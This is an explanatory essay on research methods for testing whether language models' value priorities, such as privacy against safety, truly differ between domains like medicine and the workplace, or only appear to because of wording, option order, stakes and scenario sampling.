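# Telling real domain differences in language model values from effects of wording, option order and answer format

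## What a domain effect is and what can imitate it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give advice in situations where two values conflict. To study how a model settles these conflicts, researchers write short situations, ask the model what the person in them should do, and record which side it takes. Some report that the result depends on the area of life. For example, a model may seem to put privacy first in medicine and safety first at work. A hospital or an employer choosing a model would want to know this. But a study can easily produce such a finding by accident, because a model's answers depend on the form of a question as well as its subject.

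Privacy and safety form a value pair, and a model's value priority is how strongly it favours one value of the pair when it cannot serve both. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of models facing pairs of conflicting values, defines privacy as the protection of personal or sensitive information. It defines harmlessness, which is closely related to safety, as the avoidance of physical, psychological, cyber or social harm. Privacy and safety conflict when a doctor learns that a patient who drives a delivery van has had blackouts, and the patient asks the doctor to tell nobody. They also conflict when a manager learns from a private message that an employee who drives a forklift has had blackouts. Each situation is a scenario. The domain of the first is medicine, and the domain of the second is the workplace.

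The usual measure of priority is the win rate. If a model faces 100 scenarios that set privacy against safety and picks the private option in 62, privacy has a win rate of 62% against safety. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied this to 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. GPT-4o labelled the value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the labels into four broad values. Three models then chose between the options. The pairwise win rate of value *i* over value *j* is

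$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{times the model prefers } i}{\text{dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ meet}}$$

and the global win rate of a value is the plain average of its three pairwise rates. A ranking lists the values from the highest global win rate to the lowest. It discards the distances between them, so two values at 51% and 49% can trade places after a shift of little more than a point each, and "the model puts privacy first" can rest on very little.

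Claims about domains usually describe shifts in these rates. For example, *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's rate for security is 9.3 percentage points lower in healthcare than overall, and attributes the drop to patient-centred values taking priority over safety-first reasoning.

A domain effect is an interaction between value pair and domain, meaning that the effect of the domain depends on the value pair, and it must remain when the way of asking stays the same. A gap between two domains is not enough to show one. Suppose a study tests two value pairs, privacy against safety and honesty against kindness, and always prints the privacy or honesty option first. If medical prompts simply make the model more likely to pick the first option, privacy and honesty might both gain ten points in medicine without any change in the balance between the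 values. If privacy gains ten points and honesty gains none, there is an interaction. With only the privacy pair, a ten-point gain would fit either case.

The condition about the way of asking matters most. Suppose a team writes its medical items from template A, which ends "Should the doctor keep this confidential?", and its workplace items from template B, which ends "Should the manager report the risk?" The table gives invented win rates for privacy against safety, assuming the rates for other value pairs stay the same. The team would see only the cells in bold.

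| Invented case | Medicine, template A | Medicine, template B | Workplace, template A | Workplace, template B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the template matters | **65%** | 45% | 65% | **45%** |
| Template and domain both matter, independently | **65%** | 45% | 50% | **30%** |
| The template pushes in opposite directions in the two domains | **65%** | 45% | 45% | **65%** |

If only the template matters, the team finds 65% in medicine and 45% at work and reports a 20-point domain effect that does not exist. If template and domain both matter independently, the true domain effect is 15 points, but the team reports 35. If the team had swapped the templates in this second case, it would have compared 45% in medicine with 50% at work and concluded that privacy counts for slightly less in medicine.

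### Where an apparent effect can come from

Using the same template for both domains rules out a difference in template as the explanation for different answers, but other explanations remain. The one researchers hope for is a change in priorities, where the model gives privacy more weight because the setting is medical, even though the conflict and the stakes are the same.

Different facts or stakes can produce the same gap. If the medical scenarios risk a rash and the workplace scenarios risk a death, a model with constant priorities will favour privacy in medicine and safety at work, as most people would. Chen and colleagues found that "Security & Stability" won significantly more often in a women's advice forum than in a career forum, for all three models. But each forum supplied its own dilemmas. The most common conflict in the career forum was between stability and growth, while in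 the women's forum it was between security and respect. Reversing the order of the two options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged, so option order probably doesn't explain the result, but the difference in subject matter still might. *ToolAlignBench* (2026) has the same problem. It reports misaligned behaviour in 42.5% of environmental scenarios and 24.4% of labour-rights scenarios, and suggests that safety training encodes "domain-specific ethical sensitivities". That may be true, but graver harms in the environmental scenarios would produce the same figures.

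The remaining source is the measurement itself, where a single word in the prompt can produce what looks like a domain effect. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures how sharply 14 models separate the two versions of a statement when the statement is moral, when it concerns some other norm, and when it is merely descriptive. Without a cue word, the median gaps were similar, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.64. With "is morally" in the prompt, they became 1.00, 0.69 and 0.37. A researcher who ran only the cued prompts would have reported a large difference between kinds of content. The experiment does not settle whether "morally" draws out something special about moral statements or merely fits them better as a phrase. The same uncertainty arises when a researcher puts "ethically" into the medical items alone.

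*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides a less visible case. Gringras tested six models inside scaffolds, which are software that wraps a model and hands it parts of a task. One scaffold, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the results, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The splitting step had also removed the multiple-choice options from most of the calls, so the models often received an open question where direct calls gave them a closed one. The apparent effect of delegation was therefore mixed with the effect of a change in question format, much as a difference between domains can be mixed with a difference between templates.

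### How much wording matters in current models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurement. The researchers took questions from standard knowledge and reasoning tests and paraphrased them or added typos, stray spaces, padding characters or personas, without changing the correct answers. They then compared accuracy before and after. Putting quotation marks around the prompt cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 43.5% to 21.9%. Typos lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 9.3 points, and runs of extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

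They also split the variation in each model's results into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to the model succeeding on a question in one form and failing on it in another. The form of the question accounted for roughly half of the variation in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each prompt ran only once, so random variation between runs counts as sensitivity to form. Paraphrasing, the alteration closest to what a values researcher does, had one of the smallest effects. Claude Opus 4.5 lost at most 0.4 points, though GPT-5 lost 5.7.

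Wording still affects newer models. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same length requirement in several wordings and counted the words in each answer. Eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, complied 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) tested the creativity of ten models, including GPT-6 Luna, in *AlienBench*. They found that scores were sensitive enough to wording that they average each model's scores over six prompts.

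The evidence so far concerns accuracy, obedience or invention. The results on values are more mixed, and some are reassuring. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices on 262 paraphrased prompts, which two other models had screened for equivalence. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) finds that wording moderately affects models' self-reported values, while their decisions in concrete scenarios stay highly stable. However, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) concludes that where a model's survey answers place it on a map of national cultures depends at least as much on the survey instrument as on training data. The study tried to place twelve models, but two refused some of the questions and could not be placed.

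A real change of setting can also have a larger effect than the noise from rewording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between countries on traits such as "has cooler people" as part of different writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the writing task shifted the preferences significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30. A writing task is not a scenario domain, and these counts don't measure how large the effects were. But the design is useful because it compares the effect of interest with the effect of rewording on the same model.

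### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

Wording can move answers a good deal and still leave a comparison between domains intact. Let $W_{dt}$ be the win rate of privacy in domain $d$ under template $t$, and split it into an overall level, a contribution from the domain, a contribution from the template, and whatever is peculiar to that combination:

$$W_{dt} = \mu + D_d + T_t + I_{dt}$$

Subtracting the workplace from medicine under the same template gives

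$$W_{\text{med},t} - W_{\text{work},t} = (D_{\text{med}} - D_{\text{work}}) + (I_{\text{med},t} - I_{\text{work},t})$$

The template's own contribution $T_t$ has cancelled out, but the interaction term remains. A template that makes privacy look 20 points stronger in every domain biases estimates of the true win rate but not comparisons between domains, provided both domains use it. The cancelling also fails near the ends of the scale, where a win rate of 95% has no room to rise by 20 points. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, makes the same distinction for language models that grade short written requests by learners of English. A prompt that makes the grading harsher for every response lowers all the scores, while one that makes it harsher for some responses and more lenient for others changes their order.

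In the bottom row of the table, the direction of the domain difference depends on the template. A team that kept the way of asking the same by using template A throughout would have found privacy 20 points stronger in medicine, but with template B it would have found privacy 20 points weaker. The domains do not differ when the results are averaged over the templates. A routine paraphrase check on the pooled data would also report that wording makes no difference, because both templates have the same average across domains. A null result like the one in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* therefore protects a domain comparison from wording effects only if it also holds within each domain.

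Researchers have found interactions of this kind. Zhan and colleagues found that phrasing a requirement as a prohibition lowered compliance when the answer had to have an exact number of words, but had no clear effect when any length from eight to twelve words was allowed. In Gringras's data, removing the answer options raised measured safety by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but lowered scores by 9.2 on a general knowledge test, although the two formats were also scored differently. Since the two safety tests differed this much, medicine and law may not respond alike to a change of format either. An interaction can also hide a real domain effect. For example, a model with a position lock gives the same letter regardless of which option it labels, so once the option order is balanced, its win rate will be near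 50% in any domain where the lock occurs.

A fair comparison requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems human tests, defines this as the condition that people with the same underlying trait have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Applied to domains instead of groups, it requires that a priority that stays the same across domains produce the same win rate in each.

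Running the same prompt many times does not test this. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated grades, repeated runs of one prompt on one model agreed at about .93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the choice of prompt and model was also counted as a source of error, the reliability of a single grade fell to .74.

### Crossed and nested facets

A facet is any feature of the measurement that could have been different, such as the template, the option order or the answer format. *Nested, or Hierarchical, Designs* (Berger, Maurer and Celli, 2018) defines two factors as crossed when every level of one occurs with every level of the other. If two domains are crossed with two templates, the model answers all four combinations. A facet is nested in domain when each of its levels appears in only one domain, as the templates did for the team that saw only the bold cells.

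Reusing the same numbers in different groups can hide nesting. In a teaching example from Montana State University, an experimenter takes readings from four heads on each of five machines and analyses them as if the same four heads had served every machine. There were actually twenty heads, and head 1 on machine A shared only its number with head 1 on machine B. "Prompt 1" in the medical file and "prompt 1" in the workplace file may also share only a number.

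With only one template per domain, no later analysis can separate the template's effect from the domain's, because the two never vary independently. Using a different test for each domain makes the problem worse. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) infers value priorities from 50 clinical dilemmas, each reviewed by two physicians. That design suits a study of medicine, but if its results were compared with those of an independent workplace test, the dilemmas, wording and answer format would all differ along with the domain.

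Researchers can cross template, option order and answer format with domain, though this takes extra prompts. Scenarios are harder to cross because each belongs to one domain. Penn State's *Nested Treatment Design* gives the example of cities within regions, where city 1 in the Northeast is a different place from city 1 in the Midwest. Likewise, the patient with blackouts and a delivery van belongs to medicine, and giving the blackouts to a forklift driver creates a new scenario with different facts. Researchers can instead write many scenarios for each domain and measure how much the results vary between them. If privacy's win rate ranges from 30% to 90% across the medical scenarios alone, a 15-point gap between medicine and the workplace, based on five scenarios each, could easily come from the choice of scenarios.

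## Writing scenarios that differ in domain

The same conflict can arise in different domains. A dispute over a secret, for example, can happen in a clinic, an office or a bank. Researchers can therefore write a skeleton, which is the conflict without any setting, and then place it in each domain they want to compare. Scenarios built from the same skeleton are matched. Researchers can cross skeletons with domain, using each skeleton in every domain, even though each finished scenario belongs to only one.

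*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested twelve models on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security, using 107 scenarios written from 10 templates. In one template, a competent person chooses the worse of two alternatives, which could become a patient refusing a treatment or a client refusing a settlement. The study tested whether models apply a single value as professional rules require, not which of two values they put first, but writing scenarios for either kind of test raises much the same problems.

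### From value pair to finished scenario

The first step is to define the value pair narrowly. "Privacy against safety" doesn't specify whose privacy or whose safety. A secret that endangers strangers creates a different conflict from a secret that endangers only the person who keeps it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had this problem with autonomy, which could mean a client's freedom to decide or a professional's independence from pressure by clients and employers, and they treated the two separately. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of values in long conversations, sets each of its two value pairs in five contexts to cover a range of interpretations. That supports a claim about the pair in general, but a comparison of domains needs the same range of interpretations in each domain.

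The skeleton then lists who knows what, who would lose what under each choice, how likely the harm is, and what the decision-maker can do. It leaves out the decision-maker's occupation and workplace. The listed details should stay the same when the researcher adds the setting.

Stakes need the most care, because uneven stakes could easily be mistaken for a domain effect. In a second experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same scenarios. They kept both versions on the same side of any threshold in the professional rules, so the correct answer stayed the same, but the models' answers often changed. Average agreement with the rules was 93.7% at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes, and some individual shifts were far larger. On medical confidentiality, where the rules required silence, Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes and 30.0% at high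 stakes. On medical honesty, where the rules required disclosure, Llama 3.1 70B scored 8.8% at low stakes and 100% at high stakes. In both cases the model disclosed more when the matter seemed more serious. Three of the twelve tested models also scored the answers, and the average gap stayed between 9.2 and 11.3 points whichever of them did the scoring.

Reversibility is separate from severity. An employer can repay three months of lost wages, but nobody can make a disclosed diagnosis secret again. The model's role should also stay the same, because advising a doctor differs from deciding on the doctor's behalf. Changing that role moved the average score in *ContextAdapt* by only 0.9 points, but keeping it constant takes no extra work. Legal constraints matter because a model that reports a danger where the law requires it may be following the law instead of weighing values. Finally, the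 two options should have similar length and tone, because a choice between "Keep his secret" and "Report him to the authorities behind his back" favors the first answer in any domain.

### One conflict in two domains

The van driver and the forklift driver from the earlier examples look like a matched pair, but they are not. The patient asks the doctor for secrecy, while the manager merely reads a private message. The van travels on public roads and the forklift probably doesn't. A better pair starts from this skeleton:

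> A van driver tells someone that he has blacked out twice this month and asks them to tell nobody. Another blackout at the wheel could seriously injure a stranger. If the listener reports him, he will lose his licence and his pay for three months.

The listener is the driver's doctor in one version and his manager in the other. Both versions offer the options "Keep the driver's secret" and "Report the driver's blackouts". The table shows how closely the two versions can be matched.

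| Detail | Medicine | Workplace | Can the writer match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to others | Van on public roads | Van on public roads | Yes |
| How the listener finds out | The driver confides in the doctor | The driver confides in the manager | Yes |
| Cost of a report | Three months without licence or pay | Three months without licence or pay | Yes |
| Knowledge of the risk | The doctor can assess the blackouts | The manager cannot | Partly, by giving both the same specialist's estimate |
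| Other ways out | The doctor could treat the driver | The manager could give him a desk job | Partly, by ruling both out in the text |
| Source of the duty of secrecy | A professional code with its own exceptions | Employment and data protection rules | No |
| The listener's own part | The driver relies on the doctor for care | The manager sends the driver out on the road | No |

The differences in the last two rows are part of the domains themselves. A patient may lose trust in a doctor who reports him and stop coming for treatment. A manager who keeps quiet sends a dangerous driver out each morning. Without these details, little would make the scenario medical except the word "doctor". If the model still favours privacy more in the medical version, the domain effect is real, but it includes everything that comes with being a doctor. To find out how much of the effect comes from the rules,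 a researcher could add "The rules permit a report but do not require one" to both versions and see whether the gap shrinks.

Removing the word "doctor" from a scenario would probably not remove the domain. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's comparison, average scores were 89.1% when scenarios named the profession and 88.1% when the model had to infer it. The facts and relationships in a scenario seem to be enough for the models to recognise the setting.

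Some conflicts in one domain have no counterpart in the others. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information that would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer owes honesty first to the court, even when this goes against the client's interests. In national security, some duties protect an institution or a body of classified information instead of a person, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote separate scenarios for these duties. A study of domain effects can include such cases, but it should report them separately from the scenarios matched across domains.

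### Why one good pair is not enough

Suppose the model keeps the driver's secret 70% of the time in the doctor version and 50% in the manager version. This result covers only one scenario skeleton, and another, about a cook with a hidden infection, might produce the opposite.

Psychologists have made this mistake for decades. In *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, Wells and Windschitl (1999) discuss experiments that compare people's reactions to men and women but use only one man and one woman. They argue that the functional sample size is one, however many people take part, because anything peculiar to that man or woman could explain the result. They cite research on child witnesses, in which some studies found that mock jurors believed young children less than adults, others found no difference, and others found the reverse. Most of these studies had compared one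 child with one adult. When Wells and two colleagues used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, credibility varied much more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult.

Wells and Windschitl suggest naming the example instead of the category, so that "people gave more room to men" becomes "people gave more room to Stan". Similarly, "the model protects privacy more in medicine" sounds like a finding, but naming the example makes the need for other cases obvious: "the model keeps a van driver's blackouts secret more often for his doctor than for his manager".

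The psychologist Herbert Clark named the statistical version of the mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell his illustration in *Can We Count on LLMs?*. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people, and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Each result holds for the words used, and would replicate with new participants and the same words. The error is to treat the words as fixed, as if any others would have given the same result, when they are a sample from a large and varied population.

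Ball and colleagues show that tests of language models are vulnerable to the same error. GPT-4 counted the word "mango" correctly in 48.2% of 20-item lists of mangoes and peaches. When they replaced the two words with "airedale" and "aspidistra", it counted correctly in only 29.6%. A researcher who had tested only the fruit lists would have reported 48.2%, with a small margin of error, as the model's ability to count. GPT-4 is now an old model, but this warning doesn't depend on how well it counts.

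Repeated runs don't solve the problem, because they are roughly equivalent to extra participants in a psychology experiment. Chandak and colleagues found that models gave highly consistent answers to the same clinical dilemma, even where physicians were sharply divided. A thousand runs of the driver scenario might therefore produce a very precise estimate of how the model treats that driver. The risk of a false finding can be large. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments with two common tests, one that ignores variation between items and one that ignores variation between participants. In extreme cases the tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which would be at least half the time with the usual 5% limit.

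Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, offer a general remedy, which is to treat both participants and items as samples and fit a mixed model. The model estimates the average effect and how much it varies across participants and across items. If the domain difference is large for some items and absent for others, the average becomes more uncertain. Using invented and published data, they show that leaving out either source of variation can seriously bias the conclusions. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the method to language models, treating separately started sessions as the participants and prompts or scenarios as the items. When conditions share the same items, it recommends comparing the conditions item by item, because this removes the effect of differences in item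 difficulty.

With matched scenarios, each skeleton gives one such difference between medicine and the workplace. The sample size for a claim about domains is therefore the number of skeletons, and more are needed when the differences vary more between skeletons. Twenty rewrites of the driver story add very little. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi ran every scenario ten times on each model, but they acknowledge that this does not replace having more independently constructed scenarios. Their 10 templates, with 39 sub-templates, are a small sample for claims about four professions.

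### Scenarios from other sources

Matched skeletons isolate the setting, but stories that work equally well in a clinic and a warehouse may not be typical of either. Researchers can instead ask people who know each domain to write its conflicts independently. The 50 dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used offer choices between medically reasonable recommendations, which is hard to do in a story that must also work in an office. Independent sets support claims about how a model handles the cases that the writers consider typical of each domain. They can't show that the model's priorities differ between domains, because the stakes and facts differ too.

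Language models can write huge numbers of scenarios cheaply. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 410,000, each built around two competing values. The models that wrote them had distinct styles and wrote about some topics more than others. Many scenarios were deliberately written to favour one value, because neutral versions often failed to push the tested models hard enough. This is reasonable for finding where models disagree, but it would be a problem for comparing domains if the lean were stronger in one domain than another. The researchers also removed cases where the writing model refused to produce a scenario. If a model refuses medical topics more often than workplace ones, the remaining medical scenarios may be milder.

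These problems are harder to separate from the result when the tested models write the dilemmas themselves. A model's answers then reflect both its idea of a medical conflict and its priorities in medicine. At a minimum, researchers should give every tested model the same scenarios and record who or what wrote each one, so they can check whether the domain effect depends on the writer.

Real requests for advice most closely resemble what a model will receive in use. A hospital that wants to know how often a model will favor safety on its wards should use requests from those wards and leave their stakes as they are. Matching the stakes to those in other domains would remove part of what the hospital wants to measure. But real requests alone can't show whether the model weighs the same conflict differently because the setting is medical, since the stakes may differ along with the setting.

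Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, used real Reddit posts in an experiment on how chatbots affect people's values. A language model shortlisted 30 posts of 200 to 600 words, and the researchers narrowed these to three in rounds of discussion. All three posts set personal interests against obligations to others, but one concerned a job offer, one a family quarrel over a career, and one a move out of the family home. The researchers removed identifying details but kept the posters' voices. This method preserves realistic detail while holding the type of conflict constant. With only one post for each kind of decision, it could not support claims about careers or families in general, but the researchers did not use it for that.

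### What "Growth First, Care Second?" shows about domains

Chen and colleagues used real requests on a much larger scale. They took 3,095 dilemmas from a women's advice forum, 1,760 from a career forum, 484 from a friendship forum and 389 from a men's forum. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash read each dilemma and picked one of two options without explaining the choice.

"Exploration & Growth" had the highest global win rate for all three models, and "Benevolence & Connection" had the lowest. The gap was 12.5 percentage points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for DeepSeek and 19.9 for Gemini. The top of the ranking is less certain than the title suggests, because "Achievement & Impact" trailed growth by only 1.3 to 4.9 points and none of these gaps was statistically significant. "Security & Stability" trailed growth significantly for every model. Growth also beat benevolence in each of the four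 forums, although DeepSeek's lead in the men's forum was not significant.

The clearest shifts were between the women's forum and the career forum. Security's global win rate was 5.8 to 9.2 points higher in the women's forum, depending on the model, and growth's was 7.5 to 10.2 points lower. Growth led security by 13 to 18 points in the career forum, while the two were within two points of each other in the women's forum.

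The prompt never told the models which forum a post came from, so the shifts must come from something in the posts. It is unclear whether the models responded to the setting or to other features of the posts, such as how much the person stood to lose.

Chen and colleagues calculate each value's global win rate by giving equal weight to its contests with each of the other three, so a forum doesn't score differently merely because it has more conflicts between security and growth. But the content of those conflicts differs between forums. In the career forum, three of the five most common conflicts involve "stability", one of the narrower values in their framework. In the women's forum, the four most common all involve "security". If both count towards "Security & Stability", as the name suggests, the comparison is partly between keeping a steady job and staying safe, and the case for caution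 may be much stronger in one forum's posts.

All three models received the same posts, so their agreement doesn't show whether the domain or the content of the posts caused the shift. If posts in the women's forum gave better reasons to choose security, all three models would shift in the same direction. More posts from the same forums wouldn't help, since they would presumably have the same imbalance. The win rate of "Benevolence & Connection" also suggests that content matters, since it was 11 to 14 points lower in the friendship forum than in the women's forum. It would be strange if models favored connection less because the topic was friendship. Perhaps people who ask strangers about a friendship often describe a friend who treats them badly.

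Differences in content could therefore account for all of the reported shifts. In *ContextAdapt*, changing only the stakes moved scores by about ten points on average, although on a different measure. Chen and colleagues have good evidence that these models give different advice in different forums, but not that the models have different priorities there. This could be tested by reducing a sample of the career posts to their basic structure, rewriting them to be about friendships and families, and checking whether growth still ranks first.

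### Checking the scenarios before testing the model

Writers are poor judges of their own scenarios because they know which values they meant to include. Independent raters should read the scenarios before any model answers them. The raters will inevitably see the domain, but they shouldn't know the hypothesis. Each should see only one version of each scenario, so that they don't compare, for example, the doctor's version with the manager's.

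Raters should first describe in their own words what each option protects, and only then choose from a list of values. If they describe the doctor's dilemma as privacy against safety but the manager's as loyalty against safety, the scenarios contain different value pairs, however similar the text. Two checks by Chen and colleagues show why the order matters. In one, two of the researchers reviewed 800 value labels from GPT-4o together with its reasons, and both accepted 92% of them. A plausible label is easy to accept when its justification is shown beside it. In the other, two researchers sorted 458 of the narrower values into the four broad groups themselves. They agreed on 92.4%, and the automatic grouping matched 96.7% of those. The second check is more convincing, but neither covered the stakes or whether a post favoured one option.

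Raters can assess stakes by judging how bad each option's worst likely outcome would be, how probable it is, and whether anyone could undo it. Their ratings may differ even when the facts are identical, since a blackout may sound more alarming in a clinic than elsewhere. Rewriting the medical version to sound equally alarming would make the facts unequal. It seems better to keep the facts equal and report the difference in ratings, because the impression of danger may be one way the domain affects the model.

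Raters should also say whether the text favours either option, separately from which option they would choose. Someone who would always report the driver can still notice that the scenario makes the driver sound reckless. A balanced text won't necessarily produce balanced answers, since models answered consistently on dilemmas that divided physicians. Researchers shouldn't drop a scenario because the tested model always gives the same answer, since the model's priorities would then determine which scenarios are used to test them.

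Raters who know the profession should check the legal constraints in each scenario. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi drew their rules from 24 professional and regulatory documents, but no doctor, lawyer or other professional from the four domains independently checked the scenarios. A lay reader might easily miss that a doctor in a particular country must report certain conditions. If a scenario fails a check and the writer can't fix it, the writer should drop the whole skeleton. Dropping only the medical version would leave the workplace version with no matching version for comparison.

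## Varying the wording and framing of the question

Once the scenarios match, the researcher has to decide what to ask about them. In the scenario where the van driver tells his doctor about his blackouts, the researcher can reword only the question, for example from "Should the doctor keep the driver's secret?" to "Ought the doctor to keep what the driver said secret?" The researcher can also reword the story, so that the driver "passed out" instead of "blacked out". Reframing the question as "Would you keep the driver's secret?" changes the perspective and may change what the model has to decide.

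The researcher can use the same question wording in every domain, changing only words such as "doctor" to "manager", which crosses question wording with domain. A rewording of the story applies only to that story. The researcher can make the same change in the doctor's and the manager's versions, but "passed out" has no counterpart in a story about a cook with a hidden infection, so story wordings are nested in scenarios. Framings can also be crossed with domain, but averaging over them makes sense only if they are all versions of the same question.

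### Writing paraphrases and checking them

Language models can write the paraphrases. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) started from one question, "Which of these two names do you prefer?", and asked a model for paraphrases in five rounds of ten. In each round they showed the model its earlier wordings so that it would not repeat them. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, researchers wrote a base prompt by hand and had five different models each revise it to be clear and suitable for language models.

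Neither method guarantees that the meaning stays the same. One of the 50 questions from Blumer and colleagues was "which one would you put first?", which a model can take as a question about sorting. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, one version of a values questionnaire asks how well each statement fits the model's "personality", and another asks about its "reasoning patterns". A third tells the model to answer as if it were an individual reflecting on its internal state. A model could answer these versions differently without contradicting itself.

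A safer request for paraphrases lists what each one must keep: the facts, the two options, the person who decides, and the standard for deciding. "Should" must not become "may" or "would". The request should also leave a blank for the role, as in "Should the [doctor/manager] keep the driver's secret?", so that every wording fits every domain. The researcher should drop from all domains any wording that sounds natural in only one, such as "Is it clinically appropriate to keep the secret?"

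People should then check the results before testing any model on them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had two reviewers audit 100 rewritten dilemmas with five yes-or-no checks, including whether the core conflict had survived and whether the text had changed in any unintended way. Both reviewers found the conflict intact in every case, and 94% of the dilemmas passed all five checks. For question wordings, it helps to show readers two versions side by side and ask whether anyone could sensibly give opposite answers to the two. "Put first" might fail this test for names but pass it for values, since "put privacy first" is an ordinary way to describe a priority.

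A second check uses cases with an obvious answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, and an easy version in which the car could either kill people or spare them. Models that often changed their answers to the dilemmas were highly accurate on the easy cases across the prompt variations, so they could evidently follow the instructions. If a wording produces errors on easy cases, the researcher can drop it without looking at the answers to the dilemmas. Dropping a wording because it changes those answers would be a mistake, because it would remove the variation that the experiment should measure.

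The position of the question needs as much care as its wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved their instructions, unchanged, from the user's message to the system message, which holds the standing instructions for a conversation. On 100 unedited dilemmas, this changed 22.5% of the verdicts from four models. The rate was 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four when given the same prompt repeatedly. A team that builds its medical and workplace tests in different software could easily introduce a similar difference by putting identical instructions in different messages.

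### Fifty wordings in three domains

*Bouba Beats Kiki* comes closest to the design that a study of value priorities needs, because it uses the same wordings in every domain. However, it doesn't measure moral values. Its domains are numbers between 0 and 999, baby names drawn from the most common names in the 2020 US census, and fictional cities from a list written by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In each domain, Blumer and colleagues arranged about 200 items in a random circle and paired each one with its neighbours, which gave about 200 pairs. Each model compared every pair in both orders under all 50 wordings, or about 20,000 choices per domain. They tested small, fast models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B.

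Some preferences were strong, and each model chose the larger number between 70% and 79% of the time. The title refers to a weaker preference for names with soft, round sounds ("bouba") over names with sharp ones ("kiki"). To measure the effect of wording, Blumer and colleagues calculated each preference separately for each of the 50 questions. They plotted 21 such sets of results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in every set the results differed between questions by more than chance would explain. Some preferences reversed from one question to another.

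They also estimated how much of the variation in the results came from the choice of question.

| Model | Numbers | Names | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.6% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.5% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 4.5% | 7.2% | not listed |

Two of these figures, for Gemini 3 Flash on numbers and names, were not clearly above chance. The pair of items accounted for between 3% and 42% of the variation. The remainder, more than half in every case, counts as noise, but it also includes any effect that a wording had on particular pairs, because each model answered each combination of pair, order and question only once.

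The domain most sensitive to wording differed between models. The choice of question mattered most in the numbers domain for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in the names domain for GPT-5 Mini. A researcher therefore can't assume that sensitivity to wording measured in one domain, or on one model, will be the same in others.

Position preferences also depended on the domain. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first option 63% of the time for numbers and 82% for names, which is fairly close to a position lock. GPT-5 Mini had almost no position preference for numbers (48%) or names (51%), but picked the first city only 39% of the time. If the researchers had always printed the same kind of item first, these differences would have looked like differences in taste between domains.

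Wordings often had similar effects in different domains. For example, a question that pushed a model towards the first option for names tended to do so for cities too. That is encouraging for comparisons between domains, because a shared effect cancels out when every domain uses the same questions. Commands such as "Please indicate which of these two names you lean towards" seemed to favour the first option more than other sentence types did, but Blumer and colleagues could see no obvious reason in the wording for most of the effects.

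The "put first" question stood out most. It led Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose names and cities overwhelmingly by alphabetical order, and numbers by numerical order. Only 0.2% of the model's comparisons between numbers contradicted a single overall ranking, compared with a third when the model was asked which number it "personally" preferred. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that a wording measures the intended preference.

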